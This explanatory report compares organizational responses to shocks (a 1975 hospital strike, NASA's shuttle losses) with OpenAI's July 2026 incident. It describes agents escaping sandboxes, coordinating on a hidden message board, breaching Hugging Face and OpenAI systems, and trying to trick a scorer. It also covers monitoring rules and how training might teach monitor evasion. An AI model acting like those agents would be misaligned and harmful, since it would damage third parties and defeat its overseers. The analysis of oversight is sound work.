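# How AI developers absorb or adapt to a serious safety incident

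## Jolts, absorption and adaptation

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model causes serious harm, the company that built it can change its own practices, or it can repair the damage and carry on as before. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this choice in July 2026, after its agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models, have only a short record of such failures. Hospitals and oil companies have a longer record of sudden shocks, and much of the research on how they responded starts from a doctors' strike.

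### The strike of 1975

*Adapting to Environmental Jolts* (1982), by the organization researcher Alan Meyer, compares how 19 San Francisco hospitals responded to a 30-day anaesthesiologists' strike that began on 1 May 1975. Most surgeons and referring physicians supported the strike, so hospitals had to cut elective surgery at once. Beds emptied, cash ran down, and observers predicted bankruptcies. The strike had no precedent. It was a natural experiment because it hit every hospital in the city at the same time and with roughly the same force, so differences in response had to come largely from the hospitals themselves.

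A jolt, in Meyer's sense, is a sudden, temporary disturbance that is hard to foresee, disrupts an organization and may do it lasting damage. Meyer divided the response into three phases, which Heugens and Zyglidopoulos (2007), in *Unfit to Learn?*, describe in some detail. Before the jolt, an organization can scan for trouble, write contingency plans or build up slack, meaning money, compute, staff or time beyond what current operations need. During the jolt, people decide under stress and with little time, and they tend to fall back on familiar responses. In the readjustment phase, after the jolt subsides, managers take stock and try to get back to business as usual.

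During readjustment, an organization either absorbs the jolt or adapts to it. Absorption means getting through the jolt and returning to the earlier goals, rules and division of authority. Meyer called this capacity "resiliency", which *Organizing for Resilience* (Sutcliffe and Vogus, 2003) describes as the ability to take a discrete shock and restore the prior order. Adaptation means that the jolt causes a lasting change in goals, rules, authority or spending. Meyer called this "retention", because the organization keeps something it did or learned in the emergency. How much an organization changes during the jolt is a poor predictor of whether it will absorb or adapt, as three of the hospitals show.

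### Memorial, Community and Pacific

Meyer, Brooks and Goes (1990), in *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions*, went back to the strike and compared three hospitals.

Memorial Hospital competed on cost. It normally ran with few staff and built up cash reserves, and its people valued efficiency and self-reliance. During the strike, its managers spent those reserves. They promised that nobody would lose their job, won the physicians' quiet cooperation, and ran the hospital overstaffed and at a loss for a month.

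Community Hospital did the reverse. It competed by innovating and had put its spare resources into medical technology and people, leaving little money in reserve. When the strike began, managers cut staffing, centralised decisions and turned a loose, inventive organisation into a tightly coordinated one. The chief executive later called the strike "a good experiment".

Even a drastic emergency response can end in absorption. Each hospital reversed its usual way of working for a month, then went back to its old strategy and structure. Meyer and his co-authors judged that both hospitals were better fitted to their surroundings than before.

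Pacific Hospital responded differently. Industry experts thought it was already close to bankruptcy and expected it to be the first to fail. Its chief executive exaggerated the crisis, warning staff that ruin was imminent. Pacific then used the alarm to permanently close half a dozen money-losing programmes, break labour agreements and lay off large numbers of people, and later rehired only some of them. "The strike provided the leverage we needed to cut costs," the chief executive said. By the end of the month, Pacific had a new strategy, similar to the one Memorial had followed all along.

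| | Memorial | Community | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy before the strike | Efficiency in stable markets | Innovation in changing markets | None that held together |
| Organized by | Function | Product | Function |
| Shared values | Efficiency, predictability, self-reliance | Innovation, pluralism, professional autonomy | Harmony, paternalism |
| Cash reserves | Large | Small | Small |
| Staffing | Under | Over | Over |
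| Investment in technology | Small | Large | Small |
| Response | Spent reserves, kept staff | Cut staffing, centralized for a time | Closed programmes, laid off staff |
| Outcome | Absorption | Absorption | Adaptation |

Of the three, only Pacific adapted, and its reforms had nothing to do with the cause of the strike. Pacific's costs had been too high for some time, and the jolt allowed a chief executive who wanted cuts to make them. Meyer noted in 1982 that jolts give managers an opening for unrelated changes and some theatre. A reform made after a safety incident may also last without fixing the fault that the incident exposed.

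### What predicted the response

Meyer examined four factors in place before the strike: strategy, formal structure, slack and ideology, meaning the beliefs and stories that members share about what their organization is for. According to the study's abstract, ideology and strategy predicted the responses better than structure or slack did. In *How Ideologies Supplant Formal Structures And Shape Responses To Environments*, Meyer (1982) reached a matching conclusion about ideology from observations of 19 hospitals.

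The three hospitals fit the ranking. Memorial and Pacific had the same formal structure, but only Pacific changed permanently. Community and Pacific both had thin reserves and too many staff, but Community went back to its old ways. Differences in strategy and ideology match the outcomes better than differences in structure, money or staffing. This is weak support, because all three hospitals differed in strategy and ideology, and with three cases any trait that takes three different values will fit perfectly. The main evidence for the ranking is the full set of 19 hospitals, which is still a small sample from one city over one month.

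Slack did affect how the hospitals got through the jolt. Memorial spent its spare cash, while Community cut surplus staff. A company's reserves may therefore be a better guide to how it will get through a jolt than to what it will keep afterwards. A young company's closest equivalent to a hospital's ideology is its founding ideology, the beliefs about purpose and right conduct that the founders built into it. If the ranking carries over, those beliefs should be more informative than the balance sheet or the organization chart.

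### Correcting an error and revising the rule

A company can respond to a failure in earnest and still change very little. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön explained why in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, people detect and correct an error but keep their existing goals and rules. In double-loop learning, they also revise the goals or rules that produced the error. The usual example of single-loop learning is a thermostat that turns on the heating when the room falls below the set temperature. Double-loop learning starts when someone asks whether that setting is right.

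Suppose a model under test finds a gap in its sealed environment and reaches the open internet. Closing the gap is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking why the company runs such tests on machines with any route to the internet, who may approve them, and how long a launch should wait for checks. Most faults need only single-loop learning. A developer that rewrote its rules after every bug would have little time for other work, and its staff would soon stop reading the rules. But single-loop learning is not enough when the rule itself allowed the error, because the same rule will allow another error through a different gap.

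Meyer and colleagues draw the same line for whole organizations. First-order change happens inside a system that stays as it is, like the small movements of the handlebars that keep a cyclist upright. Second-order change alters the system. They give temporary second-order change a place too, since Memorial and Community turned themselves inside out and then turned back. (Their labels differ from the ones above: they call those two responses "adaptation" and keep "metamorphosis" for what Pacific did.)

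One reason to expect mostly first-order change after a shock is the theory of threat-rigidity, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton put forward in 1981. According to the theory, decision makers under threat seek and use less information and consider fewer options, and control tightens. Sutcliffe and Vogus think researchers have treated this too much like a law. They argue that an organization can come out of adversity more capable than it went in if it has enough resources and the people close to the problem have the authority to act on it. Heugens and Zyglidopoulos are less hopeful. They say about 70 percent of organizations stay with first-order change, even in considerable upheaval, and that even these modest changes can disappear quickly once the pressure lifts. They credit the figure to work by Meyer's group, but the 1990 paper they cite doesn't contain it, so it is safer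 to say only that organizations tend to stay with first-order change.

An easier option is a symbolic response, in which a company announces a reform but leaves daily work unchanged. To outsiders, this looks like double-loop learning because the company publishes new rules and names new committees.

### When the whole industry is moving

The 1982 model assumes that there is a normal state to return to. Meyer lost confidence in that assumption while trying to build on the model. In July 1987, Meyer and colleagues began following 30 hospitals around San Francisco Bay, interviewing their chief executives every six months. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two hospitals merged, three changed owners, and seven chief executives were replaced. The researchers had planned to study how hospitals regain their balance after a disturbance, but they concluded that while an industry's order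 is being overturned, "there is no equilibrium to be sought".

Pressure on the hospitals had been building for years. A construction boom had left them with too much capacity, and new technology let physicians and outside investors compete for profitable services such as diagnostic imaging. Health maintenance organizations, plans under which the provider bears any cost above a preset rate, grew from less than 15 percent of the California market in 1983 to more than 30 percent in 1987. State and federal governments changed the payment and licensing rules in 1982 and 1983, and these changes together set off the upheaval, though each looked fairly harmless alone.

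The executives' next moves look little like the purposeful choices of 1975. Some signed contracts with as many as 90 health plans, often at discounts of more than 30 percent, without reliable figures for what their own services cost. They bought unrelated businesses, lost money on them and sold them. The executives were upbeat in July 1987, but eighteen months later they accepted that the changes were permanent, and many admitted that they had lost all but tactical control of their organizations. The 1990 paper therefore classifies change by whether it is first-order or second-order and by whether it happens in one firm or across an industry. The 1982 model covers only single firms recovering from a passing shock, so it does not account for an industry that never settles.

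Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001), in *Organizational Environments in Flux*, argue that sudden breaks in an industry disable routine responses, making an organization more likely to benefit from changing its core. But such upheaval also makes it hard to tell what caused a later change. A frontier developer releases new models every few months and reorganizes often. If it creates a safety team in the autumn after a summer incident, the incident may be the reason, or the team might have been created anyway. A safeguard written for one model can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, because the company has retired the model.

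### A shock of the company's own making

The most important difference between the hospitals and an AI developer is that the strike came from outside. The hospitals had not caused it, could not have prevented it through internal reform, and did not have to fix anything for it to end, so returning to how they had worked before was a reasonable aim. A safety incident is the developer's own doing and results from the way it was already working. Absorbing the incident, which counted as success at Memorial, can therefore leave the fault in place.

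An incident also brings blame and legal liability. These give a company a reason to change that no hospital had in 1975, but also a reason to describe the failure narrowly, because a frank internal account would help anyone who wants to sue. The strike hit every hospital at once, so none lost ground to a rival by taking time to respond, whereas an incident usually hits one developer while its competitors keep going. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm and by luck did not, brings even less pressure to change because there may be no victim to complain and no outsider who knows.

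Shell offers a closer parallel. In 1995 the oil company planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic, and faced protests and boycotts in Europe. Shell's own decision caused the crisis, and the public blamed the company for it. Heugens and Zyglidopoulos, who followed Shell for thirteen years, found that the crisis led to a fundamental transformation, but that some of the lessons took hold only years later. They attribute such slowness to the fact that an oil company's installations are expensive and very hard to redesign, and that it needs the consent of many outside parties to use them. They expect companies of this kind to protect their technical core from disturbance and adjust around it.

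An AI developer has less excuse for adapting slowly. Data centres are expensive and slow to build, but much of what makes a model safer to run is software and staff time, which a company can redirect within weeks. Developers may still protect their core activity, which is training new models. After an incident, a developer could change its communications, policies and customer terms without changing how it trains models.

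### Four tests of adaptation

Companies announce reforms after most serious failures, so an announcement alone does little to distinguish adaptation from absorption or from a symbolic response. Four questions are more useful for telling them apart.

1. **Did authority move?** Community's managers centralized power during the strike and gave it back afterwards. At an AI developer the thing to look for is a decision that now belongs to somebody else, such as the power to halt a reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. A new safety committee that can only advise the people who decided before does not pass.

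2. **Did the company accept a lasting cost?** Memorial's losses were heavy, but they stopped when the strike stopped. A fine or a two-week pause is a cost of that sort. Compute set aside permanently for monitoring, the automated checking of a model's actions and reasoning for signs of harmful behaviour, costs something every day, since the company could have used it to train or sell models.

3. **Did the change survive the next product deadline?** Reforms are easy to keep while nothing is waiting on them. Many developers have a safety framework, their published rules on which safeguards a model needs at which level of capability. A stricter framework counts for something once it has held up a launch that the company wanted. Shell's slow change is a warning against judging too early in the other direction, because a company that seems to have learned nothing after six months may yet change.

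4. **Did an outsider verify it?** Pacific's chief executive said that the hospital had come out of the strike in far better shape, and chief executives do say such things. The better evidence is that industry experts, who had earlier put Pacific among the hospitals without a coherent strategy, reclassified it. For an AI developer the equivalent is an evaluator with enough access to see the safeguard working, and the freedom to publish if it is not.

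## What OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that the company never planned to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet, but the agents found a way out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, source code and some private data. About 1,200 agents had shared tips on a secret message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to an investigation by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which the journalist Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack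 on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own.

### From detection to the quarantine

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had exposed any OpenAI data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems, which the agents were now attacking too. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents gained administrator access to a computing cluster and read 956 stored keys and other secrets.

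On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were looking at the same attack. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

As emergency measures, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut off all outgoing network access from the sandboxes where research models ran code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month later, the company also froze research runs on its most capable models if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the frozen workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026)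 said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity".

Quarantining the research model took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

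OpenAI was slower to explain itself. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. On 29 July, OpenAI said that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings, and that METR and Redwood would study the models' behaviour and publish their own account.

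On 5 August, OpenAI staff revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months. One of the speakers, Michael Dalton, said that OpenAI had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported his remark two days later.

### Astra and the pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. The term comes from OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out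 a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at High.

The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model. The framework already required OpenAI to slow development in this situation. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

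OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and had used the time to attack its own research systems to find weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and study how the models behaved. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Other research and work on customer products continued.

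The announcement also included lasting rules that required stronger isolation for research workloads that run untrusted code, and monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI said this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also promised to rewrite the Preparedness Framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been imaginary when OpenAI wrote most of the document.

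### The reports and the launch

OpenAI published the promised technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary called the incident a "warning shot". The company admitted that one of its teams had already seen some of the misbehaviour in late May. It had moved staff onto security, safety and alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend), and the largest run was still on hold.

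METR and Redwood published their own report the same day. It was 91 pages long, more than twice the length of OpenAI's, and drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR thanked OpenAI for the access and called it an "excellent precedent". But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the months of build-up and the company's response.

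Despite its limits, the investigation by METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer for any task and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its own summary of 26 August.

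OpenAI's report revealed less about the company itself. Forlini noted that it left out the prompt the researchers gave the agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and included nothing about what OpenAI's employees had been thinking. The report explained in detail why an agent joined the attack, but not why OpenAI staff who had noticed earlier misbehaviour in May and June let the runs continue.

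OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after it had taken responsibility for the break-in and 16 days after it had announced the pause. The release was phased, and at first only businesses had access. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that he suspected the company would from now on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

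### What the incident caused and what Astra caused

OpenAI's explanations for the slowdown are not entirely consistent. In its 18 August post, it presented the incident and Astra as separate developments that together made the work more urgent. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported. Altman gave another reason, telling a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

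If Astra's abilities were the main cause of the slowdown, OpenAI might slow down much less after another incident that did not coincide with a model with similar abilities.

Some of the measures have a clear cause. OpenAI introduced the July freeze, the block on ExploitGym and the quarantine to contain the incident, before the Astra finding. The extra restrictions on Astra came from the framework, which would have required them even if no agent had left its sandbox.

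It is harder to tell what caused the two-week pause because OpenAI did not date it. If the pause was over by 18 August, as the announcement's wording implies, it began no later than 4 August. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, and Dalton was already describing slower research on 5 August. The incident is therefore the more likely cause, although staff may already have seen worrying early results from Astra when the pause began.

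OpenAI attributes the wider monitoring, the stronger isolation and the rewritten framework to both causes, and the public record does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also says that many of its methods for improving alignment were in development well before the incident, so some of the changes would probably have come anyway, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

The two causes were also more connected than OpenAI first suggested. On 7 August the company said that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The technical report confirmed this, but added that another model from Astra's family had attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model had different post-training from Astra, the late stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Mowshowitz counted this among the two most important new facts in the report. The incident itself had therefore given OpenAI a reason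 to worry about Astra.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most specific new procedure is for responding to alarms. Automatic detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity.

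If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In late June, on-call staff looked into an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The new rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep a run going after a severe alert. If they can't show that nothing is wrong, the run is stopped.

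If the 12:03 alert on 19 July had paged the teams under the new procedure, they would have had to pause the activity by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes they could have traced the alert to the right evaluation. The alert came from a conventional security tool, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later.

OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its current monitoring system as a whole would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote in plain words what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely, and the next failure may look different.

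The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI says teams are "expected to" pause, which is weaker than requiring them to. As of 26 August, the company was still building tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and deciding who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon pointed out that monitoring also produces false alarms, and that people who see too many of them stop looking. Under the 30-minute rule, a severe false alarm can halt a run, so staff may come under pressure to raise the threshold for an alert. By 3 September, OpenAI had not published how often the alarm went off or how often anyone paused a run.

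The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a deeper problem, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced. If the monitor catches an agent misbehaving during training, and the company discards that agent's attempt and continues with the rest, the remaining attempts include any misbehaviour the monitor missed. Training could then gradually teach the model to evade the monitor. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this, but that many details still needed work.

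### Absorption or adaptation

The table applies the four tests to each main measure as of 3 September. "Open" means the public evidence did not yet settle the question.

| Measure | Main cause | Did authority move? | Lasting cost? | Survived a product deadline? | Verified by an outsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on research runs with code or internet access | Incident | No | No | No | No | Absorption |
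| Quarantine of the research model | Incident | No | Small | Open | No | Absorption |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Probably the incident | No | No | No | No | Absorption |
| Extra restrictions on Astra | Astra | No | Open | Yes | Open | Absorption |
| Hold on the largest run | Both | Open | Open | Open | No | Not yet known |
| Stronger isolation of research workloads | Both | No | Yes | Open | No | Not yet known |
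| Wider monitoring | Both | No | Yes | Open | No | Not yet known |
| 30-minute alert rule | Both | Partly | Open | Open | No | Not yet known |
| New procedure for escalating misbehaviour | Incident | Promised | Open | Open | No | Not yet known |
| Rewritten Preparedness Framework | Both | Open | Open | Open | No | Not yet known |
| Investigation by METR and Redwood | Incident | No | No | Open | Partly | Not yet known |

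No measure counts as adaptation yet, partly because OpenAI had had less than seven weeks. But more time is unlikely to change the result for the measures in the absorption rows. The freeze and the two-week pause resemble the temporary reversals at Memorial and Community during the 1975 strike.

The restrictions on Astra passed the hardest test, because they held back a product that OpenAI wanted to sell. But the company was following a rule it had written in 2023, so its rules and division of authority stayed the same. The restrictions are therefore good evidence that the framework could bind OpenAI, but little evidence that the incident changed the company.

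OpenAI's wider monitoring comes closest to adaptation. It uses computing power every day, and it covers any model at or above a set level of capability, so it will not lapse when OpenAI retires a model. As of early September, no outsider had seen it working. METR and Redwood had studied the agents' behaviour during one week in July, before the new system existed.

### A costly response or a short delay

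OpenAI's response was unusual, and some observers judged parts of it favourably. The company took responsibility the day after it linked its agents to the break-in, gave outsiders transcripts that companies normally keep private, and held back planned training. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Mowshowitz, who is scathing about how OpenAI let the incident happen, still judged that the slowdown was more than talk, because it held back both Astra and its likely successor.

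The measures may also reflect a change of mind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the incident had begun a broader shift in how AI developers thought about building larger models safely. A single anonymous source is thin evidence, but the claim fits Altman's remark in August that it was "a good time to slow down".

On a sceptical reading, OpenAI briefly delayed some work before a major launch. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", since it covered one kind of training on some models. Altman reassured customers at the time that OpenAI still expected to release great new models soon and that the slowdown affected "further-out releases". Astra came out within weeks.

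Self-interest could also explain much of the response. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that no company wants to train models that break out of their containers, sabotage their own usefulness and create legal liability. On this view, OpenAI stopped because its training was going wrong, as developers have done before without calling it a safety measure. Mowshowitz partly agrees and cites Anthropic, which had to rewind its Mythos model's training after an alignment mistake.

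Safeguards adopted out of self-interest are no less effective, but they are likely to be shorter-lived, because the company can be expected to relax once the immediate trouble has passed. Axios also quoted Freedman as saying that how long the efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

Astra's release date cannot settle the argument. OpenAI had announced no date before the incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether the launch slipped by a week or several months. The model could have reached customers quickly because the safeguards were ready, or because OpenAI did not want to wait.

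The hold on the largest training run is a better test, because OpenAI has most reason to protect the training of bigger models. Unlike the two-week pause, the hold also had no announced end. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but it did not say in its posts of 18 and 26 August how much would be enough.

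## How warnings are noticed, classified or dismissed

A company can learn from a failure only if someone recognizes that something failed. After someone notices an anomaly, that person or a colleague classifies it, for example as a bug, a security breach or a quirk of the test. The classification largely determines which team hears about it, and that team fixes the part it is responsible for. A warning can get lost at any of these steps even if everyone does their job competently. The best-known examples come from NASA, which lost two space shuttles 17 years apart. Both times, engineers had seen the fault on earlier flights.

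### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed the gap between segments. No shuttle had launched on a colder day, and cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concludes that managers had mostly followed the rules, which over several years had come to permit the fault. Vaughan had begun the study assuming that they knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. A group finds that a part isn't behaving as designed, studies the evidence, decides on technical grounds that the risk is acceptable, and carries on. It then compares the next anomaly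 with the last one instead of with the original design.

By design, hot gas should never have reached the space shuttle's O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by about a twentieth of an inch. Tests indicated that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, so the engineers had a safety margin for erosion that the design had ruled out. They found more erosion in 1984 and 1985. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through a primary ring and damaged the backup. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

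The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying with the booster joints below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. In the discussion, participants compared only the flights that had come back with damaged O-rings in the joints, and found no clear pattern with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, using data NASA already had before the launch. Heat damage had occurred on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, but on every colder launch.

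Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy," which can occur without anyone hiding anything. Each team explains an anomaly away before sending a summary up to the next level, so the people at the top read that the problem has been dealt with. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that this account emphasizes culture when it should emphasize power, since managers with a schedule to keep overruled engineers who had said no. Both accounts fit the final evening, but Vaughan's better explains the preceding four years, when many of the engineers themselves judged the joint safe to fly.

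### Columbia

After 1986, NASA redesigned the joint and reorganized its safety staff. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry sixteen days later, and again seven people died.

The design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning with damage that ground crews could patch, managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem.

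The label mattered most in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another flight. Managers had classed earlier foam losses from that spot as "in-flight anomalies", which had to be formally resolved. This time they assigned an ordinary task, with a deadline that let shuttles keep flying in the meantime. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to require proof that it was safe.

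Diane Vaughan helped the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compare the Columbia and Challenger accidents, and the board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. This fits what Argyris and Schön call single-loop learning, because NASA corrected the error after Challenger in 1986 but didn't change how it decided which errors counted.

### Lucky escapes

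Foam strikes and O-ring erosion were near misses on many space shuttle flights before they killed anyone. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that near misses make people less careful.

In one experiment, participants, including students and NASA staff, rated a fictional project manager who was short of time and had skipped an investigation into a possible design flaw on an unmanned spacecraft. One group read that the mission went well, another that the flaw caused a problem and the craft was lost, and a third that the flaw caused the same problem but the mission was saved because the sun happened to be in the right place. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants judged the manager whose mission was saved by luck about as favourably as the one whose mission went well, and judged the one who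 lost the craft much more harshly.

Another experiment put participants in charge of a rover on Mars with a severe dust storm in the forecast. Everyone was told that driving through such a storm carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking a wheel. Some also learned that the rover had already driven through storms unharmed. About three quarters of those people chose to drive on, compared with about one in eight of the rest. The people who knew about the earlier drives felt that the same odds were less dangerous, though they did not dispute them.

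A rover that runs a 40 percent risk in each storm will survive three storms in a row about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. Outside the experiment, engineers seldom know the true odds, and when they don't, a safe return is some evidence of safety. NASA's engineers reasonably counted it as evidence, but they gave it more weight than a few safe returns justified.

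The effect also depends on how people see the near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Participants had no job or launch date at stake, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a company, though their direction matches what happened at NASA.

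### Learning from very few events

An AI developer has a harder problem than NASA had, because it may see only one serious break-in by a model before replacing that model with the next. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn more from so few events. An organization can collect more detail about the event and ask people with different jobs and interests how they interpret it. It can also study near misses and invented but plausible events as if they had happened.

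When two aircraft almost collide, airline staff can take the episode as proof that the system is dangerous or as proof that its last line of defence works. March and his co-authors call the first reading "the reality of danger in the guise of safety". They also say that a good lesson must be shared, so that members of the organization can act on it together, and true, in the sense that it helps them predict what happens next. People at a company can easily agree that "it was a security breach, and we fixed it", whether or not that lesson helps them predict the next incident.

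OpenAI has used both methods since July. It searched the reasoning and actions in millions of its models' past attempts for similar behaviour, with a monitor it had tuned to the behaviours already found in this incident. It also built a new test that measures how readily a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

### Attention under threat

The warnings discussed so far arrived when people felt safe, whereas threat-rigidity theory concerns how people respond once they feel threatened. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton gathered studies of individuals, groups and whole organizations and argued that all three consider less information and tighten control under threat. As a result, people do more of what they know best. This helps when the threat is familiar, since the practised response is probably right, but when the threat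 is new, they rigidly apply the wrong response.

Experiments support the theory only in part. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly (1985) had groups of management students run a simulated company under time pressure and the threat of losses. The groups used less information, as predicted, but did not tighten control. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas (1991) found that people under stress became more receptive to what a partner told them, regardless of the partner's status. The evidence from the San Francisco hospitals is also mixed. Community centralized its decisions during the strike, as the theory predicts, but Pacific used the threat to change nearly everything.

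OpenAI's response fits the control half of threat-rigidity theory better than the information half. After 20 July, teams across the company reported regularly to its executives, and engineers cut off network access first and considered exceptions later. But the company also let outsiders read transcripts and kept widening its search, where a rigid organization would have ended it. The theory cannot explain the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, because nobody there was behaving as if under threat at the time.

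### The warnings of May to July 2026

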